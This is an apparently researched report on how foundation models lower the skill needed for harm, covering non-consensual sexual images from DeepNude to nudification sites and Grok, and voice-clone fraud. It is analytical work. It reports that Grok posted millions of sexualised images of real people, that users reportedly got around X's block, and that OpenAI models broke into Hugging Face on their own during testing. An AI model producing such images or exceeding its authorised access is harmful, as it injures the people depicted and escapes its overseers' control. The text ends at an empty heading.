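### The 2024 verdicts on cyberattacks and sexual images

Kapoor and colleagues analysed two harms. For cyberattacks, they considered only the automated search for weaknesses in software, and judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, including "fuzzing" programs, which feed software many unusual inputs to see what breaks. Defenders could run the same tools first, and many organisations paid outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect, since a provider cannot easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a programmer checking their own code.

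The researchers reached the opposite verdict on sexual images made without consent. They called the marginal risk considerable and thought it would be hard to defend against. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, and by 2020 a bot running on simpler AI had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models added to the risk because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person. Once somebody had shared a tuned model, people without expertise could use it far more easily than Photoshop. Many of the underlying models ran on a phone or laptop, so there was no realistic way to stop them spreading, but the researchers saw some scope for action against the tailored models and the distribution of the images.

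The policy brief *Governing Open Foundation Models* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2023) had already used this difference to identify a gap in proposed licensing schemes. The image models behind these harms take far fewer resources to train than the models those schemes would cover, so licensing only models that use a great deal of computing would miss the harm with some of the best evidence behind it.

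The cyber verdict is out of date because it was made in February 2024, before agents could carry out long technical tasks. In 2025 an agent placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio and colleagues report that agents can now find previously unknown software flaws. The verdict was also narrower than it may sound, since Kapoor and colleagues wrote that malware needed a separate analysis and complained that other researchers often lumped such threats together.

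Their reasoning about defence has held up better, because the same ability helps the people who repair software. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google agent that reportedly foiled a 2025 attempt to exploit a flaw. But the original verdict assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. A large software company may well make that investment, but a small business with no security staff may not.

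The conclusion about images depends much less on forecasts of future models, because the models of 2022 and 2023 were already good enough to cause harm.

### Harms that need a specialist

The skill a harm requires also depends on whether someone has to adapt the model first. Hughes and colleagues give Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, as an example of the easy case. In early 2026 people used it to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent, which led to calls to ban the platform. These users did not need to retrain a model or find a specialist seller. Other harms begin with skilled work on a model, but Hughes and colleagues note that those harms can also be severe and occur in large volumes.

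A harm can move from one group to the other. The tuned image models that Kapoor and colleagues describe took some knowledge to make, but later users only had to download them. The number of offenders therefore depends on whether each of them has to repeat the specialist's work.

### A prediction to test

Together, these arguments imply that foundation models should reduce the required skill most where their output is itself the harm, and less where the output is only one step towards reaching a victim and collecting money.

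The invented fraud figures from earlier illustrate this. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of producing a working output from 0.1 to 0.9. If the output is itself the injury, 100 attempts now cause 90 harms instead of 10, an increase of 80. In the fraud, the novice must also deceive a victim and collect the money, so 100 attempts produce 18 successes instead of 2, an increase of 16. Harms per attempt rise ninefold in both cases, so the predicted difference is in the number of additional harms.

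Fraudsters are also more likely to have had a good alternative, such as the bought kit in the earlier example, so AI could add little. This second effect does change the ratio and may matter more than the first.

The prediction needs qualifying, because large uplift should appear only where the output itself does the damage and used to require skill to make. A threatening message frightens its reader, but anyone who could write could already produce one. The same output can also serve different purposes. A fake nude harms the person it depicts as soon as others see it, but a blackmailer who makes the same picture still has to get the victim to pay.

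The prediction would be wrong if making fake sexual images still took considerable expertise. It would also be wrong if cheap voice clones and AI-written malware let many novices complete profitable crimes even though the later stages stayed as hard as before. A rise in attempts alone would not show whether the prediction is right, since most of the new attempts might fail.

### The moving baseline

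The baseline for all these comparisons changes as models spread. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes two kinds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. According to the paper, developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they refer to.

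The post-AI baseline rises quickly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. Help that only a closed service can give today may therefore be available from a freely downloadable model next year, and would then be part of the baseline for the next model.

OpenAI's release of its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", the change relative to existing technologies, because a developer can do little once an open model is out. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three families of open models from Chinese companies, among others. On a test of practical biological knowledge,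 the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, but other leading open models performed about as well as gpt-oss, so the release changed little by that standard on this test. A comparison with a person using a search engine in 2022 could have given a very different result.

Both baselines are valid, but they answer different questions. A company deciding whether to release one more model has good reason to ask what is already available. To learn how far foundation models as a whole have lowered the skill needed for a harm, researchers have to compare them with the tools people had before. Otherwise an open model could appear harmless because a closed model already offers the same help. The 2024 verdicts are limited as evidence of this overall effect, since Kapoor and colleagues compared open models partly with closed ones.

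### Small increases that add up

Critics of marginal risk are alarmed that the shifting baseline can hide a large total increase. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that novices succeed at some harmful task 10 per cent of the time without AI, and that each of eight successive models adds five percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase over the previous model, but by the eighth release novices succeed 50 per cent of the time.

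*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer can bring any increase in risk below an acceptable limit by taking smaller, more frequent steps, and that ten companies that each add 1 per cent in a month together add 10 per cent. The first claim is right, but the second assumes that the increases add up. If the ten models are nearly identical, a criminal who has one gains little from the other nine.

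Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI by October 2025, and that at least six of them referred, explicitly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly admits the change, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

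The reasoning is that a criminal refused by one model can turn to another. Williams and colleagues point out that it holds only if criminals know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The first two conditions seem especially doubtful for novices. A novice is more likely to have heard of a popular chatbot than of an obscure alternative, and may be unable to set up an open-weight model. Safeguards on a well-known service could therefore stop many unskilled people even when an expert can easily avoid them.

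Williams and colleagues also compare the companies to operators of asbestos mines. In their example, a worker has spent time at five mines, and exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine. Some courts would still hold all five liable, and the researchers suggest that similar reasoning could apply where several models contribute to a sexual image made without consent.

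The alternative is to measure risk against a fixed historical baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, accepts in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that marginal assessments may allow "risk creep", but warns that fixed standards could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The companies' frameworks also concentrate on catastrophes, such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and were never meant to catch most of the narrow harms discussed here, however much those increase.

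Much of this criticism applies more to how companies use marginal risk than to the six steps themselves. Kapoor and colleagues state that their method cannot be used to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits against the risk. It also does not cover unforeseen dangers. A developer could follow it and still report the total increase in risk since 2022 alongside the increase since the last model, which would make the small increases visible.

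### Agents and the later steps

The prediction also assumes that AI helps mainly with making the tool. If agents could find victims, hold conversations with them and handle the proceeds, fraud would become more like image abuse, where a person asks for a result and receives it. Hughes and colleagues doubt that this has happened, but they give a reason to take the possibility seriously. Legitimate companies are putting much of their AI effort into administration, customer service and finance, the same kinds of work that hold criminal businesses back. Criminals could adopt the resulting products without inventing anything.

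Agents can already combine several technical steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). This is strong evidence that agents can carry out intrusions, but the models did not have to extort anyone or launder a payment.

Those last steps differ from programming because banks, police and technology companies keep changing their defences in response to criminals, whereas a coding problem stays solved. A fraudster also needs things other than skill, such as an account that a bank will not freeze. Agents may therefore take longer to remove these obstacles than they took to remove the need to write code. However, better translation and more patient conversation could make victims easier to reach well before anyone automates the collection of money.

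## Sexual images made without consent: when the output is the injury

Fake sexual images are a good test of the prediction that foundation models matter most where their output is itself the harm. Each new method of making these images changed the skill needed by both the person who wanted the image and the person who built the tool.

### Photo editing and the first face swaps

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski et al., 2024) describes an early method in which people cut faces out of magazines and taped them onto explicit pictures. These fakes were fairly easy to spot. Photoshop later allowed more convincing ones, but the result depended on the editor's skill. According to Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, a skilled editor needed several minutes to turn a clothed portrait into a realistic nude. The app's programmer said a few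 hours of tutorials were enough to learn how. He was defending his product, but even if learning took several times longer than he claimed, a patient amateur could have managed it.

The first AI tools took more expertise to use than Photoshop. In November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" started a forum for putting the faces of famous women into pornographic videos, and the username became the word for the technique. Vice reports that a believable face swap then took hundreds of pictures, days of processing and an expensive graphics card. By January 2018 forum members had written an easier program, and many more people began making videos "with varying success", according to Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, still judged many available programs unsuitable for amateurs because they required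 some programming and a powerful graphics processor.

Someone without those things could pay a specialist. Ajder and colleagues found individual sellers charging $30 for a custom face-swap video, and websites charging as little as $2.99. Collecting enough pictures of the target was probably a bigger obstacle for many buyers. One website required 250 photographs and took two days to process them. A fan could find that many of an actress, but few people could find that many of a colleague or classmate. In the deepfake pornography that Ajder and colleagues analysed, 99 per cent of the people depicted worked in entertainment. That figure may understate the share of private victims, since public websites tend to attract videos of famous people.

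### DeepNude

In June 2019 an app called DeepNude removed nearly all of these requirements. A user installed it like any other Windows program, opened one photograph of a clothed woman and received a fake nude about 30 seconds later. The Next Web (2019) noted that it worked offline, so nobody could monitor what people did with it. The free version put a large watermark over the picture, and the full version cost $50. Vice's reporters got passable fakes from sharp, well-lit pictures of women in swimwear, but the program often failed on unusual angles or clothing. It gave men female anatomy because its developer had trained it only on images of women.

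The developer, an anonymous programmer, still needed skill. He had started studying the basics of AI about two years earlier. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had published free software in 2017 for turning one kind of picture into another, and he trained it on more than 10,000 nude photographs.

DeepNude did not use a foundation model. It could do only one task, and its developer had to collect the training pictures himself. Yet it cut the skill users needed almost to zero three years before open image models became popular. How much skill today's tools save therefore depends on the baseline. They require far less than Photoshop or the face swaps of 2017, but hardly any less than DeepNude. Their advantages over DeepNude are better pictures, a wider range of scenes and less work for whoever builds the service.

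As with LabHost, one builder equipped many people. Ajder and colleagues report that DeepNude had 95,464 active users in June 2019, most of whom probably arrived within a day of Vice's article. The app's creators then shut it down, saying they had "greatly underestimated" demand (*'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor*, 2019). Other people repackaged and shared copies of the program, and two new websites sold a version advertised as improved, starting at $1 a photograph. The creators sold DeepNude the following month for $30,000.

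### Open image models and the people who tune them

From 2022 anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that generate images from text. Enthusiasts fine-tuned them to depict particular people and shared the results. Kapoor and colleagues were worried about this practice.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how much of this sharing happened in public. By the end of 2024, Civitai, a website where people exchange image models, had 34,439 models that their uploaders had labelled "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Uploaders applied the label loosely, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open model, on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face. Judging from names and descriptions, they found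 that 2,083 of these were meant to depict real people. Of those 2,083, 96 per cent depicted women, an often-quoted figure that does not describe the larger "Celebrity" set.

Neither count measures abuse directly. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and 0.2 per cent were tagged "nude". These tags probably understate how many models were meant for sexual images, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide a model's purpose. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and nobody can see what people made on their own computers after downloading a model.

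The paper estimates that a person could make one of these models with as few as 20 photographs, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and about 15 minutes. These figures come from uploaders' descriptions and online tutorials; the researchers did not make a model themselves. The 15-minute figure comes from a single video, and some of the most popular models used around 200 photographs. Hawkins and colleagues call the process widely accessible because they consider the hardware ordinary, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes 24 gigabytes as still out of reach for many users. Consumers can buy graphics cards with that much memory, but the cards are expensive and most households do not own one.

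The disagreement matters less because few people have to do the tuning. Only 2,804 accounts uploaded all of the "Celebrity" models. One account uploaded 975, and about half uploaded only one each. The average model had about 430 downloads. Users still had to install software and run the model on a computer with a suitable graphics card, which is more than DeepNude required in 2019. Once a model was public, it was also hard to withdraw. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that when Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them elsewhere.

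### Websites that need one photograph

Nudification apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexualised image, and the user doesn't even have to install software. Gibson and colleagues examined 20 such websites in July 2024, which they found through campaign groups and ordinary web searches. Nineteen specialised in images of women. Eighteen offered automatic undressing from an uploaded photograph, and nine also offered to place the person in a sexual scene. Ten mentioned the consent of the person depicted, but none checked whether that person had given it.

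On the 19 automated sites, the cheapest paid option averaged 31 cents an image and ranged from 6 cents to a dollar. The remaining site, which employed people to make the images with AI tools, charged $20 an image, about 65 times the automated average. The DeepNude copies of 2019, which started at $1, are a better baseline than hired work for judging the effect of foundation models. The average price had fallen by about two thirds from that level over five years, and the user's part of the work had scarcely changed.

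Builders probably gained more than their customers did. Many of the sites referred to open-source models as their foundation, which would have saved their owners the work that DeepNude's programmer did. Five of the 20 also sold other businesses access to their model for $20 to $299. A newcomer who bought this access could open a nudification site without having a model, and would need only the skills to run a website and take payments. But Ding and colleagues observe that nudification services do not specify which model they use, and that nobody has yet studied the link between the services and the underlying models. Gibson and colleagues uploaded no photographs, so they can describe what the sites advertised but cannot confirm how well any of them worked.

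A later study by Kaylee Williams, a doctoral student at Columbia Journalism School, found much the same market in 29 apps chosen from 101 candidates. Bernard (2025) summarises the results in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps*. All 29 could make sexual images of women, and only 12 could make them of men. Often a single photograph of the person's face was enough. About two thirds of the apps rewarded users for recruiting others, and 26 had a free trial or a free tier. These free versions may be limited, since the free nudes in Gibson and colleagues' sample were all blurred or heavily watermarked. Williams excluded apps that did not require users and subjects to be adults, so her results omit the least guarded part of the market.

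### Grok

People have also made sexualised images with general-purpose chatbots. Ding and colleagues cite an investigation by the magazine Wired that found people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. With Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, this happened on a different scale because Grok had its own account on X, the social network xAI owns, and answered requests there in public. A user who came across somebody's photograph could write one sentence underneath it, and Grok would post the altered picture. The user did not have to find a specialist website or pay anything.

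X introduced a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. For the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) obtained counts from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

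Those totals include innocent pictures, so several groups estimated the sexualised share. The Times used two AI models to sort 525,000 images from the first week of January, and journalists checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41 per cent of all the images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures). Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published her results. The hourly averages in the first two rows below are calculated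 from the totals.

| Who estimated | Period | What they counted | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of women, men and children | About 3 million | About 11,400 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 160,000 | About 6,700 |

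The three estimates agree fairly well, given that they cover different days and use different definitions. Sampling error matters little for the figure of 3 million, because a random sample of 20,000 should put the share within about one percentage point, or fewer than 50,000 images.

The definition makes a much larger difference. The Center counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so an ordinary beach picture could qualify. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center also did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented. The 3 million may therefore include pictures people made of themselves or of invented characters. The figure is best read as an estimate of sexualised images,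 of which an unknown but probably large part showed real people who had not agreed.

Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise, because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Even if only a tenth of the Times' 1.8 million images showed real women who had not consented, Grok would have posted 180,000 such images in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The videos and images are not equivalent, because a video usually takes more work to make and many of the Grok images stopped short of nudity. But the people in the Grok images had to see them appear publicly under their own posts.

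### What the restrictions did

On 9 January xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. On 14 January X announced a further block meant to stop the account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that users could easily get around the block. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

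The best measurement of the effect is in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics. The group had found that around half of the images in a sample from late December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the proportion was below 10 per cent.

This share does not show how many images Grok made in total. Conger and colleagues write that the first restriction significantly reduced the total but give no figure. If the total fell as well as the share, the number of sexualised images fell by more than the share suggests. For example, if the total had halved while the share fell from 50 to 10 per cent, the number of sexualised images would have fallen by 90 per cent.

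It is also hard to credit the second restriction with the improvement, because AI Forensics took its sample just as X was announcing that restriction. Either the payment requirement drove away the people who wanted these pictures, or X had started blocking requests before it said so.

Neither restriction covered Grok's separate website and app. AI Forensics reported on 20 January that people could still make far more explicit images there, including full nudity. Some users may have moved from X to the app, where their images were private and outsiders could not count them. The restrictions reduced what appeared in public on X, but their effect on the total number of images people made is unknown.

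### The specialists who remain

Specialists kept making sexual fakes after a chatbot could do the work. Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts from a public forum where people ask strangers for such fakes, starting on 27 January 2026, about two weeks after X's second restriction. Using automated classifiers, they identified 24,105 fakes, a third of them videos. They also counted 16,876 requests and found a matching response to 22.6 per cent. The true rate is probably higher, because the software could match a response to a request only if it recognised the same face in both pictures.

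Most posters were anonymous, but 61 regular contributors who used names produced a fifth of all the fakes, and one of them produced 780. Seventeen of the 61 also gave others technical advice.

Some people wait for a stranger to fill their request even though a website charges a few cents. Cui and colleagues say that requesters generally lack the expertise to do it themselves, but cost and privacy are likely reasons too, because paying a website can leave a record. By the researchers' figures, a video clip from one commercial service costs about 17 times as much as an image, and running a video model at home can take three times as much graphics memory. A person with the right equipment and experience can therefore still offer explicit video that a casual user lacks the means to make.

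Three quarters of the requests concerned non-celebrities, as did 55.8 per cent of the finished fakes. Cui and colleagues compare this with 4.7 per cent in earlier research and conclude that the abuse has moved from public figures towards people whom the users know. Such a shift is plausible, because one photograph is now enough, whereas a website in 2019 required 250, but its size is doubtful. Earlier researchers looked mainly at sites such as a marketplace that allowed only fakes of celebrities, which explains part of the difference. The non-celebrity category also covers strangers and people with a modest online following, as well as friends and classmates.

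### Ease, visibility and the number of people

Lower skill requirements cannot explain the surge on X, because the websites of 2024 already required only a photograph and a few clicks, and writing a sentence is not obviously easier. Many users did not write their own requests. In *Grok’d*, the research organisation CIR analysed 1,625 abusive requests it had collected in one hour on 7 January, and more than half repeated the same or similar wording.

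The change was that the tool was free, it sat beside the photographs, and every picture it posted showed other users what they could ask for. The timing supports this explanation, because the feature was already available two days before the surge, which began when Musk drew attention to it. The fall in the number of images once users had to pay supports it too, since subscribing takes no skill. Subscribing also makes a user easier to identify, as CIR points out, so cost may not have been the only deterrent.

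The number of participants is less certain than the number of images. None of the Grok estimates includes a count of users, and CIR found that a substantial share of the requests it collected came from prolific accounts. A fourteenfold increase in images could therefore have come from a much smaller increase in the number of people making them.

Nudification websites provide better evidence that participation can grow even when the skill needed does not fall. DeepNude's site had 545,162 visits in June 2019. Ding and colleagues cite a study by the company Graphika that found 34 nudification services had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. That is at least 44 times as many, although many visitors probably only looked. The user's task was about as simple in both years, but in 2023 there were more services, and they advertised on mainstream social media.

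The builder's position changed more abruptly. Until late 2025, most people who wanted such a picture and could not make it themselves depended on someone who had chosen to build a tool for that purpose. With Grok they used a general product, and the important decision was how much its owner allowed it to do. CIR notes that ChatGPT and Google's image generator, which filter requests or prohibit explicit content, have seen far less visible abuse, and takes this as a sign that basic safeguards work. That is probably partly right, but those products also do not post their pictures under a stranger's photograph on a social network, so misuse would attract less attention and fewer imitators even if their filters were no better than Grok's.

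## Voice-clone fraud: the clone is easy, the fraud is not

Copying a voice now takes about as little skill as faking a nude photograph, but a fraudster still has to persuade someone and collect the money. If the earlier prediction is right, easy cloning should have increased the number of convincing cloned voices much more than the number of successful frauds.

### From hours of recordings to a few seconds

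Computers once needed a lot of recorded speech from a person to imitate their voice. Tacotron 2, a speech system Google described in late 2017, learned from about 24 hours of recordings of one professional speaker. It had to learn pronunciation and intonation, as well as the speaker's voice, from those recordings alone. A forger could instead splice old recordings together, but The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) noted that this would probably also take many hours of audio.

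Most of what a text-to-speech system learns from hours of recorded speech is common to everyone who speaks the language. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018), Ye Jia and colleagues at Google therefore used separate networks for recognizing voices and for speaking. They trained the first on recordings of thousands of people until it could tell speakers apart. It turns a clip into a list of numbers describing the voice, and clips of the same person produce similar lists. The second learned to read text aloud in whatever voice such a list describes. Copying a new voice then took only a few seconds of audio, though the speech still sounded less natural than a person's.

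Later researchers trained on far more speech. In January 2023 Microsoft described VALL-E, a model trained on 60,000 hours of English that could copy a voice from a three-second sample. Microsoft did not release it, but that same month the start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service to the public. Later in 2023 Jonathan Anderson told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that the technology was easily available to "anyone with a credit card".

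Amateurs had usable tools before the services of 2023. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, Bateman (2020) wrote that any technically savvy person could make synthetic media, sometimes with a free website or phone app. He still expected many criminals to keep using older, simpler tricks, because those were proven and often less trouble. The newer services mainly improved the quality of the clone and removed the need for technical skill.

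### The British energy firm

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller wanted €220,000 sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the executive sent it. The money went on to Mexico and then elsewhere. The fraudsters rang again to say the parent company had repaid the sum, and a third time to ask for another payment. By then the executive was suspicious because the repayment had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number, not because of the voice.

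Nobody has proved that the callers used AI, though newspapers often describe this as the first fraud with a cloned voice. The claim comes from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, who believed the callers had used commercial software. The victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and Kirsch found that one such product made a realistic copy of Kirsch's own voice. A good mimic on a telephone line could have given the same impression. Investigators identified no suspects, the police closed their inquiry, and The Wall Street Journal mentions no recording that an expert could have examined.

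Voice-cloning software could have replaced a human mimic, but the callers still had to know who reported to whom, invent a believable reason for the payment, and control a Hungarian bank account from which they could quickly move the money.

Vice reported on another attempt, in 2020, which failed. The audio did not sound enough like the chief executive it imitated. Nisos, the security company that investigated, wrote that a criminal with a synthetic voice still has to manipulate somebody into acting.

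### The Biden robocall

The best account of the time and money needed to clone a voice comes from a robocall sent in January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters heard an imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told reporters that he had made the audio and showed them how. According to NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), the audio took him less than 20 minutes to make and cost $1, and he received $150 for the work.

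Carpenter was an amateur in audio, but he had done web design, built programs and experimented with AI. He said that anyone could learn the method from YouTube, which is probably true, though he already had some practice from imitating a senator for the same client.

Everything else came from other people. The client, a political consultant with about 20 years of campaign work and extensive experience of automated calls, supplied the script. A Texas telemarketing company placed the calls, which officials estimate reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the New Hampshire Democratic Party. The consultant later admitted organising the scheme, and NBC Miami reports that he was fined $6 million.

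AI made it easy to fake Biden's voice, but doing so was not very hard without AI. Many people imitate Biden, and the consultant could have looked for an impressionist willing to do the job. The scheme was also simpler than a fraud, since nobody had to send money or even answer. ElevenLabs, whose software Carpenter had used, closed the account only after the calls had become national news.

### A box to tick

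Cloning services could make this harder by checking that the person whose voice they copy has agreed. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, an assessment of six popular products. It concluded that four of them did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. These four only asked the user to tick a box declaring that the speaker had given permission. Two of the six charged for a custom clone ($1 and $5), and the rest were free.

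NBC Miami counts five products with weak safeguards instead of four, because the testers easily defeated the check on a fifth. Only the sixth, Descript, had a somewhat effective safeguard, which required a recording of a specific consent statement. A voice clone made with another company's product could supply that recording, so the safeguard also depends on what other products allow.

At least one of the four companies has since changed its product, though perhaps not by much. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America asked federal and state regulators to investigate that company, Speechify. The Federation's *Draft Complaint*, prepared by law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, alleges that Speechify now shows users a script but does not verify that they read it, and still relies on the tick box for consent. Cloning was free in 2025 but now comes with a plan advertised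 at $19 a month. The Federation says that Speechify bills a full year at once, which would be $228. That price might deter a teenager planning a prank, but it would hardly deter a fraudster who hopes to collect thousands of dollars.

The Federation also points out that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. That total covers all impersonation scams, with or without AI, so it does not measure the effect of voice cloning.

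### Whether listeners can tell

A voice clone must sound both human and like a particular person. Barrington and colleagues (2025) tested both in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They played people two voices and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning that some voices might be artificial. Listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). In a separate task, people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

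*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a much larger experiment, found clones less convincing as copies of a person. It collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 public figures. Tang and Groh made the clones with a commercial service from recordings averaging about 12 seconds.

| What listeners compared with a real recording | Share who heard one speaker |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
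| A different recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A real recording of someone else | 26% |

Listeners took a clone for the real speaker 59 per cent of the time, but they recognised two real recordings of the same person only 69 per cent of the time. The 26 per cent for two different people came from a hard comparison, because Tang and Groh chose speakers of the same sex, age group and type of accent. Measured from that 26 per cent, a clone came about three quarters of the way to a real recording (33 points out of 43).

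Scam calls put listeners in a different position, and only a small study has imitated them. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 openings of calls about subjects such as bank fraud and lottery prizes, half read by people and half by AI. They correctly judged whether the speaker was human or AI only 37.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also report that listeners had almost no ability to tell the two apart, but that should have produced a score near 50 per cent, so the lower score suggests that something consistently misled them. It may have been a peculiarity of the four voices used, two human and two AI. The AI voices were stock ones, so the study tested whether they sounded human, not whether they could pass for someone the listener knew.

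It is hard to say how these findings apply to a parent who hears what sounds like their child in trouble. In Tang and Groh's experiment, listeners failed to identify the public figure in 78 per cent of trials, whereas a parent knows the child's voice well. Earlier research suggests that people who know a speaker are less likely to mistake two recordings of that speaker for two different people. Familiarity might lead a parent to overlook oddities in a clone, or to notice ones that a stranger would miss. Bateman expected many victims to blame a bad line for any flaws, or to be too upset to think about them.

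Detection may also matter less than these experiments imply. Bhatti and colleagues cite research on ordinary telephone scams in which people often complied despite voicing suspicion. A convincing voice does not guarantee success, however. In 2023 a lawyer told a United States Senate panel about a tearful call from his "son", who said he was in jail after a car accident that had injured a pregnant woman. A man posing as the son's lawyer then told him to wire money. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) recounts that he was ready to send it, and that the attempt failed only because his real son happened to call.

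### The FBI's figures for 2025

In 2025, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)'s centre for internet crime complaints counted those involving AI for the first time. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, out of just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. The shares in the last column below are calculated from the FBI's totals.

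| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
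| Posing as government | 260 | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All types | 22,364 | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Voice cloning accounts for an unknown share of the AI column. Investment fraudsters, who caused more than two thirds of the AI-related losses, also use fake celebrity videos and chat programs that can hold thousands of conversations at once. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, most resembles the 2019 case. It may involve a cloned voice, but often requires only a well-written email.

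The crime most associated with voice cloning is the family "distress" call, which the FBI includes under confidence fraud. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these calls in 2025, or about $1 of every $4,000 in all reported losses.

### Too few counted, or too hard to complete

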